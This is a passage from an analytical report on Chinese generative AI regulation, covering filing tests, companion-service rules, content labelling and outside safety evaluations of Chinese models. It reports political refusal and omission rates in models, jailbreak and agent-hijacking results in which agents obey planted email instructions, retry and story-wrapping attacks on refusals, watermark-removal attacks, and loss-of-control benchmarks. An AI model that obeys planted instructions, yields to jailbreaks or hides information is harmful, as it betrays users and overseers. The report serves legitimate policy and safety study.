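| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Fines set in the text itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's three-month deadline would have been hard to meet. A filter can block a sentence within minutes, but changing the model takes longer and may not work. For example, if a chatbot has learned a false story about a mayor from thousands of web pages, further training may stop it from telling the story when someone asks about the mayor by name, but not when someone asks about scandals in that city. The final text drops the deadline but still requires providers to correct the model. It also adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities, which makes it stricter than the draft in this respect.

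The exemption for research and internal use probably mattered most to companies. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public, but the Chinese sentence could also mean that the draft covered development only when it led to a public service. The drafters removed this ambiguity in July by adding the exemption. The law firm Han Kun (2023) wrote that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI to make their staff more efficient.

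The exemption also leaves a gap in human control. A company can train a very capable model and let it run software on internal systems for months without having to test it under the Measures. The exemption makes sense if the danger lies in what the public reads, but much less if an AI system could escape its operators' limits before any customer sees it.

### What providers owe, and what officials may ask

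Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's answers as the producer of the content. A social media platform can blame the user who wrote an offending post, but a chatbot company has nobody else to blame. Companies that offer a model to other businesses through a programming interface (API) also count as providers.

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or spreads false and harmful information. It also protects people against discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy. Providers must also use lawfully obtained training data, label generated images and video, handle complaints, and keep minors from becoming addicted to the service. If they discover someone using it for illegal activities, they must act against the user, keep the records and report the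 case.

Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, what types of data it includes, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give them technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. In the draft, the CAC had described similar material as information that could influence users' trust or choices. The final article covers only inspections and gives users no right to see this information.

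The Measures mostly encourage national control rather than require it. Article 6 promotes independent innovation in algorithms and chips, and the use of "safe and reliable" hardware, but does not require anyone to buy Chinese products. The CAC has firmer powers over services from abroad. If one breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

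Article 17 requires services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The CAC runs the separate model filing under the same Measures. The detailed tests are in TC260-003, a TC260 document from February 2024. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET translated both versions under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026).

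### Cleaning the training data

A company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a general-purpose chatbot must first check its data and model against 31 risks. Both versions of the TC260 document sort these risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
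| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless medical answers | 20 |

The first group is broader than its name suggests, because it includes content that would worry any government, such as instructions for terrorism. Political control is still prominent in it, and help with cyberattacks has no separate category.

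Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means mainly the first four groups of risks, the company must not use the source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters all the data it has kept.

People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the filtered data. At least 96% must be clean, so up to 160 of 4,000 can be bad. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. In a collection of one billion web pages, 2% would be 20 million pages. The 2025 standard applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video.

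TC260 also wants a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data but sets no ratio. The 2024 document banned any information that Chinese law requires companies to block. A strict reading of this ban would exclude Wikipedia. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

The strictest data test in the 2025 standard concerns privacy. The company draws at least 4,000 items from all its training data, and none may contain personal information unless the person agreed or the law allows its use on other grounds. If one item in 1,000 broke this rule, the chance of drawing 4,000 clean items would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. A company that had copied much of the Chinese internet would be very unlikely to pass unless it relied on those other legal grounds. CSET's translators doubt that the state can enforce the standard's more stringent measures, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models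 quickly.

### Two thousand questions

For the chatbot itself, the company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly.

People then check the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks its answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

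TC260 applies this limit to the model's original output, before any other program processes it. A company therefore can't pass by adding a filter and needs something close to the "intrinsic security" that NSFC asked researchers to study.

Two more question banks test when the chatbot refuses to answer. Each has at least 500 questions, and the company draws at least 300 from each. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, such as how to organise an armed uprising, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse at most 5% of those.

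The second limit makes crude censorship risky for the company. A chatbot that rejects every question containing the word "Xinjiang" would do well on the first bank, but it would also refuse harmless questions, such as what the region's capital is. Both documents tell providers to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce forbidden content.

However, a company can satisfy the rule on refusals with answers that repeat the official account. TC260 asks for content that conforms to "mainstream perception", and the test counts refusals but not omissions. A two-sentence reply about the Cultural Revolution that leaves out the deaths would count as an answer.

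The 2025 standard has the 90% pass rate in its main text and the limits on refusals in an appendix "for reference". Companies still have good reason to meet all the limits, because TC260 wrote the standard to support filing.

### From the assessment to a filing number

The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Under the 2024 document, it marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If it fails a requirement, it can still explain that another measure has the same effect, or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later, and report that it meets the rules "partially". If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report, though one person may sign in two of these roles.

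The company files through the local internet regulator, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. Officials can use the same standard for their own tests. In February 2026, Beijing's authorities said filing took two months on average, after they had introduced one-to-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then they had completed 216 filings, more than any other part of China.

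A company that only connects its app to another company's filed model can register the app with the local regulator and needs no national filing. This gives developers a strong reason to build on models that the CAC has already reviewed. The 2024 document also required anyone using another company's model to choose a filed one. TC260 left this requirement out of the 2025 standard, but local registration is still open only to apps that use filed models.

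By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Announcement on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"). Live services must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The CAC completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

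Services that skip the process risk removal. Yin and colleagues expect the CAC to look for unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, and they expect services that have many users or produce illegal content to face the most risk. They also mention that the authorities are prosecuting the founder of Alien Chat over pornographic content that the service generated.

### A fixed test and a persistent user

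A score of 90% on 1,000 questions is less exact than it looks. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions one could ask, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

so the 95% margin is about two percentage points either way. A chatbot whose true pass rate is 89% would still reach 90% about one time in six. If its developer ran the test five times with fresh samples, it would have a 60% chance of passing at least once. Neither TC260 document limits the number of attempts.

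A chatbot can also score well on average while failing completely on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on separatism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could get every question wrong on separatism and two other risks with about 25 questions each, and still score 92.5%.

A bigger problem is that companies can test a model on the same questions they used to improve it. The 2025 standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require different questions for the final test, so a model may pass after learning those answers and little else. Monthly updates to the question bank help, though the company also writes the new questions.

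Even an honest score says little about someone who keeps trying. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one minute and a forbidden answer the next. Suppose a certain prompt succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A chatbot that failed on only 5% of test questions would pass the test easily. But if each try had the same independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 95% after 59 tries, so a persistent user might still get the answer they wanted within a few hours.

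The calculation assumes that each prompt fails 5% of the time. A 5% failure rate across the test could also mean that the chatbot always fails on 50 of the 1,000 questions and never on the others. Repeating one of the other 950 would then never produce a failure, and a user would have to find a different wording. The official test requires one overall score, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Asking each question 20 times would distinguish between them, but it would mean checking 20,000 answers instead of 1,000.

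TC260's better defence against repeated attempts is to suspend the user. Under the 2024 document, companies had to take measures such as suspension after three consecutive forbidden inputs, or five in a day. A user whose prompt works 5% of the time would have only a 14% chance of success in three tries. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limits, which it must announce to users. If a company allowed 20 tries, the chance would be back at 64%. Any limit also requires the company to notice the attempts, and it may never detect a user who hides a request in an innocent-looking story.

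The 2025 standard includes more on robustness than the 2024 document. Companies must regularly look for backdoors and monitor inputs for adversarial attacks. To pass, they have to show that they have detection measures and keep records, but they are not scored on how many attacks those measures stop.

### Political refusals, and how far filing explains them

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics for *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused to answer 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, and they remained more restrictive when the questions were in English. Several of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

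Omissions are harder to detect than refusals because the reader has to know what is missing. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara looked for them by giving DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and comparing the reasoning it wrote before each answer with the answer itself. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or reworded. The omitted material included references to government accountability and to citizens organising. DeepSeek had evidently learned this material, so gaps in its training data cannot explain those omissions.

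The filing tests give companies a clear motive to train models this way. TC260 judges the original output, so the tests also help explain why a copy running outside China can still have political limits, as China Media Project found with DeepSeek's R1.

But the tests do not explain a refusal rate of 36%. DeepSeek's rate is far above the 5% limit for questions a chatbot should answer and far below the 95% minimum for questions it should refuse. The 145 questions presumably include both kinds. Chinese internet companies had also learned to be cautious long before 2023, and they may refuse more than TC260 asks because an awkward answer about a leader could hurt them much more than an unhelpful one.

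A better test of filing's effect would compare a model before and after its developer prepared it for review, or compare a filed chatbot with the same developer's version for foreign customers. Neither study does this. Filing is very likely one cause of the political limits, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### Companion services

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures for services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or study tools unless these involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article.

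As with the 2023 rules, the final scope is narrower than the draft's. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered any emotional interaction with a humanlike service. The final version added the word "ongoing", which excludes, for instance, a shopping assistant that briefly comforts a customer whose parcel is lost.

Providers must assess a companion service before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when new technology changes it significantly. The monthly threshold is low for a country that had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026 (China Daily, *AI focus shifts to application and regulation*, 2026). Repeating the assessment as a service grows improves on a single test before launch, because some harms become visible only when many people have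 used a service for months. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are, and how it recognises and handles a user in crisis. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

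Providers must make clear to users of all ages that they are talking to an AI. They must also remind users how long they have spent on the service after every two consecutive hours, which Latham & Watkins lists among the measures for users who show signs of excessive dependence. The service must stop promptly when users ask to leave, so a virtual girlfriend, for example, may not plead with them to stay. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

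These duties protect a person's control over their own relationship with a machine, so they come closer to protecting human control than most of the 2023 rules do. The list of banned content still opens with threats to national security and state power. To notice dependence or despair, a provider has to analyse intimate conversations, and the same records would be valuable to an advertiser or the police. Unless the law provides otherwise, the measures restrict sharing with third parties and require separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information.

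The fines are as small as those for recommendation algorithms, except that they can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers people's lives and health and causes harm. An order to stop the service would hurt a successful company much more than a fine.

Zhang Ying argues in *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"* (2026) ("From 'functional drift' to 'cost pressure'") that regulating by type of service misses part of the problem, because people also become dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone may start by asking for help with an essay and end up discussing their loneliness every night. Whether the rules then cover the chatbot depends on whether officials judge it by what the company designed it for or by how people use it.

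Age is also an imperfect guide to who needs protection. A depressed 30-year-old may be in more danger than a pensioner in good mental health, but the special protections are for minors and the elderly. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) ("Precise regulation of humanlike AI interaction services"), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin propose that regulators also consider users' mental condition. Providers would then have to collect even more sensitive information, or infer it from conversations.

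## Labels on AI-generated content

Companion apps must remind users that they are talking to a machine. But people who see an AI-generated video in a feed did not choose to use an AI service and may not know how it was made. Chinese rules therefore require labels on the content itself. Some labels are visible to viewers, and others are stored in the file's data, where companies and officials can read them.

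### From deepfake rules to a mandatory standard

The duty to label AI-generated content began with the Provisions on deep synthesis, which the CAC and the industry and police ministries issued in November 2022. They took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the official term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and it includes deepfakes. Article 1 lists the purposes of the rules, naming core socialist values and national security before citizens' rights.

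Article 16 required providers to mark content in a way that did not affect its use and to keep logs, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. Article 17 also required a conspicuous label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as a swapped face or an imitated voice. Neither article set a common format, so one company's platform might be unable to read another company's hidden mark.

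The CAC and three other departments filled this gap in March 2025 with more detailed rules, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The technical details are in a national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard is mandatory, unlike the recommended standard for testing chatbots, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes mandatory standards as having almost the authority of law.

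### One video, from generator to viewer

A video generator must put a notice such as "AI-generated" at the edge or in a corner of the opening picture. The notice must stay visible for at least two seconds, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels for a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The notice must appear both on the app's screen and in any file the user downloads. For sound, a company can use a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

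The generator also writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, the data stored with a file to describe it, such as a photograph's date and camera model. The label identifies the clip as AI-generated and includes the name or code of the company that generated it and a number unique to the clip.

The user then uploads the clip to a video platform, which checks the metadata. If the platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the clip, the platform tells viewers the clip may be AI-generated. If it finds neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the clip as suspected AI content. The standard gives these cases the values 1, 2 and 3 in the metadata.

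An uploader's admission thus counts for less than the metadata, presumably because the platform cannot confirm what the uploader says. In each case, the platform adds its own name and its number for the clip to the file. The standard allows only one hidden label per file, with room for one platform, so the label cannot record the clip's full history across platforms.

| Party | Must add | Must check | Must keep |
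|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Visible and hidden labels | | Logs for at least six months, if it supplies content without a visible label |
| Platform | A notice beside the content, and its own details in the metadata | Metadata, the uploader's declaration, traces of AI | |
| Uploader | A declaration, using the platform's labelling tool | | Existing labels intact |
| App store | | Whether an app offers generative AI, and its labelling documents | |

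The logs cover cases where a generator leaves out the visible label at a customer's request, which is allowed if the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. A film studio, for instance, may not want "AI-generated" across its footage. The hidden label is still required. Companies must also submit labelling documents when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

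### When a label does not survive

Labelling is a robustness problem because files change as people share them. Metadata is separate from the picture, so it can be accidentally lost when an app converts or compresses a file. The flood clip would then move from the first of the platform's three cases to the second, or to the third if the uploader doesn't declare that it is AI-generated. A viewer who receives only the middle of the clip may also miss the opening notice.

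The standard reserves space in the metadata for a digital signature, a code that lets a platform check whether somebody has altered the label. Signatures could also expose a false "AI-generated" label added to discredit a genuine but embarrassing video. But companies don't have to use signatures, which don't help if the whole label is missing. The Measures ban maliciously removing, altering or forging labels, as well as tools for doing so, but this does little to prevent accidental loss.

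A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Suppose a secret key randomly assigns +1 to half of an image's million pixels and −1 to the other half. The generator makes the +1 pixels one brightness level lighter, out of 256 levels, and the −1 pixels one level darker, which nobody will notice. To look for the watermark, a program multiplies each pixel's brightness by its key number and averages the results. In a typical unmarked image, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving an average within about 0.1 of zero. In the marked image, the average is close to 1. Adversarial examples also work by adding up many tiny changes.

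Ordinary editing can disturb such a pattern, so practical watermarks are more elaborate. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner tested image watermarks against a deliberate attack. After the attack, the detector found even the most resistant watermark in only 43% of marked images. The Chinese Measures encourage watermarks, and the standard permits but does not require them.

Without metadata, a watermark or a declaration, the platform has to judge from the content. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Compared with older benchmarks, open-source detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector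 whose near-perfect score is halved does little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, and detectors have presumably improved since, but so have the generators. Shanghai's grants for identifying AI-generated content address this problem.

### Human work with an AI label

Even a very good detector can put many labels on the wrong videos. Suppose users upload a million videos, of which 200,000 are AI-generated. Metadata and declarations identify 190,000 of these. The platform runs a detector on the remaining 810,000, which consist of 10,000 AI videos and 800,000 human ones. The detector catches 90% of the AI videos and wrongly flags only 1% of the human ones:

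- AI videos flagged: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- human videos flagged: 0.01 × 800,000 = 8,000

Of the 17,000 videos marked "suspected", 47% are human work, although the detector is right about 99% of human videos.

If metadata and declarations had identified only 100,000 AI videos, the detector would have flagged 90,000 of the remaining AI videos and the same 8,000 human videos. Only about 8% of the "suspected" labels would be wrong. Viewers should therefore trust a "suspected" label less when the first two checks identify more of the AI videos.

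A platform can flag fewer human-made videos by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more AI videos. The Measures set no maximum error rate for detectors and no procedure for contesting a wrong label. The label "suspected" accurately conveys uncertainty, but it could still harm someone who films a real flood if viewers dismiss the footage as fake.

### Enforcement since the rules took effect

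Regulators first acted against mobile apps. In November 2025 they summoned operators over missing labels, ordered corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). In February 2026 they announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, TechNode (2026) reported. Many of the offences involved more than missing labels, including invented incidents and impersonation of public figures.

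The best-known case came on 28 April 2026 and involved three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, whose international version is CapCut; the character app Maoxiang; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reproduces the CAC's notice in rough English. The CAC found that the products had not "effectively" implemented the labelling rules, in breach of the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Measures on generative AI and the labelling Measures. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible.

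Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The notice also omits which labels were missing, so other companies could learn from it that regulators will act against a company as large as ByteDance, but not what ByteDance did wrong.

In its notice of 15 September 2026, the CAC described a smaller case, in which a Sichuan company ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, for AI chat and image generation. The company had added no visible labels, no hidden labels in the metadata and no labels on exported files, and it had skipped its security assessment. Regulators ordered the mini-program offline. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, concluded that companies must check the exported file and its metadata as well as what appears on screen. The announced measures against ByteDance did not include a shutdown, but the Sichuan company's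 missing assessment may explain the difference.

The CAC also ran a four-month campaign against improper AI content, announced on 30 April. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over 6 million items, by the CAC's July count. The targets included missing labels, unfiled models, weak safety filters and "data poisoning", which means planting misleading material for models to learn from. Huawei's app store added a special check of filings and labels. The second phase, on false, violent and other harmful content, led to the removal of another 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) ("CAC pursues second phase of campaign against AI misuse").

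These totals do not show how many offences concerned labels, or what share of AI content is now labelled. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were produced in 2025. Even if all 5.61 million items had been unlabelled clips, they would equal less than 0.3% of that output. Checking a sample of AI videos from the main platforms for correct labels would give much better evidence of whether the rules work.

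The CAC has also extended labelling beyond AI. Since May 2026, anyone who posts a short video must choose one of six tags: fiction, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or no label needed. When CCTV tested twelve platforms about a month later, ten enforced the choice, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let users publish without choosing a tag. By 10 July the main platforms had corrected or added tags about 1.275 million times and removed 241,000 videos. The examples the CAC published were staged stories that could mislead viewers without any AI, such as one about a single father who takes his child along on food deliveries. According to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) ("New rules take effect in China from September"), makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, series with very short episodes, have had to put a notice in every episode since 1 September.

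### Tracing fraudsters and identifying speakers

The CAC's explanation of the Measures, which zgm.cn reposted, says the labels are meant to alert users and to help with supervision and tracing. The visible label helps viewers judge what they see, while the hidden label mainly helps companies and officials. Neither helps anyone stop an AI system, so labelling contributes little to human control in that sense.

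Hidden labels could help police trace AI-generated recordings. For example, a woman might receive a recording in which her grandson seems to beg for money, and give the file to the police. The hidden label would contain the name of the company whose software made the voice and the recording's number. If the company had kept a record linking that number to an account, the police could find the account holder, even if somebody else sent the file. The legal scholar Li Zonghui argued in the Global Times article *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* that labels can deter intentional fraud.

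Labels probably deter careless fraudsters more than professional ones. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer can produce a recording with no label, and a victim who hears a fake voice on a live phone call has no file to examine.

The same steps would lead officials to whoever made a satirical clip about a mayor. The label does not contain the person's name, so other viewers can't use it to identify them, but the state still can. Under the Measures, companies are to share label information to help fight crime, but the Measures don't specify which officials may ask who made a clip or require a court's approval. Because Chinese rules on content also cover harm to the nation's image, officials may want to trace critics as well as criminals. A satirist who uses a popular app and obeys the labelling rules would be easier to find than a fraudster who does neither.

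Chinese platforms already know a lot about their users, so the label adds most when a file has spread beyond the account that first posted it. A viewer needs to know only that AI made the clip. The unique number is for record-keeping and tracing, so its harm to anonymous speech is best weighed against the crimes it helps to solve. None of the CAC's enforcement cases described here involved police finding a fraudster through a hidden label. Police could evidently find some offenders without the new system. In March 2025, six months before the new labels became compulsory, they traced an AI-written rumour about a celebrity to a named user, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

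## How Chinese models perform in state and independent safety tests

A company preparing a chatbot for filing can write the questions, run the test and sign the report itself. CAICT, the American and British governments and the consultancy Concordia AI test Chinese models from outside the companies. They have found that many of these models fail under deliberate attack, although DeepSeek's latest model is considerably safer than the previous version.

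Some of the tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, and others measure safeguards, such as refusing to help with a break-in. A model that can't break into a network does little harm by agreeing to try, so weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable.

### CAICT's fifteen models

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to take part. The benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, and safety in applications. It included an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

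CAICT published less on such subjects in 2025. Its May update covered only hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In a later CAICT report, all fifteen models tested for hallucinations had a rate above 10%. Hallucination tests do not measure whether a model would help someone commit a crime.

In July 2025 CAICT released a more relevant test, of models that write computer code. Such a model can do harm by writing malware on request, or by writing an ordinary program with a hole that lets intruders in. CAICT tested nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the grades:

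| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

"Controllable" is only the name of the best grade here and does not refer to human, political or national control.

A state body with no obvious reason to make Chinese companies look bad judged that eleven of the fifteen models posed a medium or high risk. But the sample is a poor guide to the industry because Alibaba made nine of the fifteen. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so one mistake at Alibaba could lower several grades.

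### What anonymous results leave out

CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so readers can't tell which two of the fifteen models were high-risk. A hospital choosing a coding assistant can't use the grades to avoid those two. Researchers can't repeat the test on the same models or check later whether the developers fixed the problems.

CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200% rise in harmful output when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. The rate therefore tripled, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 25% to 75%. If CAICT had named the model, other testers could have measured the rate themselves.

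CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Anonymity makes it easier to recruit participants, because a company that expects a bad grade has less reason to stay away if it won't be named. CAICT could keep some of this benefit by giving developers a few months to fix a model before naming it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

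The few results that name the model are more useful. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on "sensitive" categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. Users can often read the reasoning, but a company that checks only the final answer would miss such material.

Researchers at Peking University found another fault in R1, which CAICT also reported. When they entered the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree", which sounds like an ordinary programming exercise, the model kept reasoning endlessly. Random garbled characters could have the same effect. Someone could use this to tie up a company's computers without asking for anything forbidden, so testing whether the model refuses forbidden requests would not reveal the problem.

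### The 2026 version adds frontier risks

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. The new version added "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for specific sectors, such as energy, finance and transport.

The first results from 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, such an agent might refuse to write an insult but follow instructions in a malicious message to delete a user's photographs. This may be partly because Chinese developers have been required since 2023 to test what their chatbots write, but have faced much less official pressure to test what agents do.

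CAICT's plans for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The tests that ChinAI highlighted from the announcement included tests of coding models, smartphones, and platforms for developing models, as well as automated tests with agents. CAICT had listed loss of control among the risks to measure, but as of spring 2026 it had given no date for publishing results on the full range of frontier risks.

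### American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. CAISI tested whether the models would comply with plainly malicious requests that used a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With one common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

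CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions planted by a stranger instead of the user's. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's email might obey a hidden instruction in one message to send the user's password to the stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models.

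The difference in jailbreak results is too large to be due to chance. But the jailbreak was well known, so American developers had plenty of time to train their models against it, and an unfamiliar one might have worked on more of those models. The results are also for models from 2025, which are several generations behind DeepSeek's current ones.

CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese model, in December 2025, focused on capabilities and censorship. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect. Moonshot may have trained the model to be more careful in Chinese, or the model may have learned the Party's views from Chinese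 texts.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint American and British tests of how well Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, could hack. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% for its progress, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It never reached the last and most serious stage, which was running its own code on the target. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

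The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company.

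In this assessment, Kimi K3 was a less capable hacker than the best American models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the hacking the testers asked for. The assessment can't show whether the American models' safeguards would have worked better, because the testers had switched them off to measure the models' full ability.

### How Concordia AI's monitor measures risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers many more models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, followed 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia uses existing public benchmarks to give each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Models with high capability and low safety are the most worrying, and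 a Risk Index tracks the combined danger in each area.

A simplified index shows how the two scores can interact:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100.

A model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 90 has a risk score of 5. If its capability rises to 80, its risk rises to 8. If its capability stays at 50 but its safety falls to 70, its risk triples to 15. Concordia's weighting may differ, but in any such index a modest loss of safety can raise risk more than a large gain in capability. Readers therefore need both scores to understand why a model's risk has risen.

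Concordia found that the highest Risk Index reached so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This record can never fall, and one reckless model can raise it even if every other developer becomes more careful. The figures therefore describe the worst model available, which is the one a criminal would look for, rather than the typical model.

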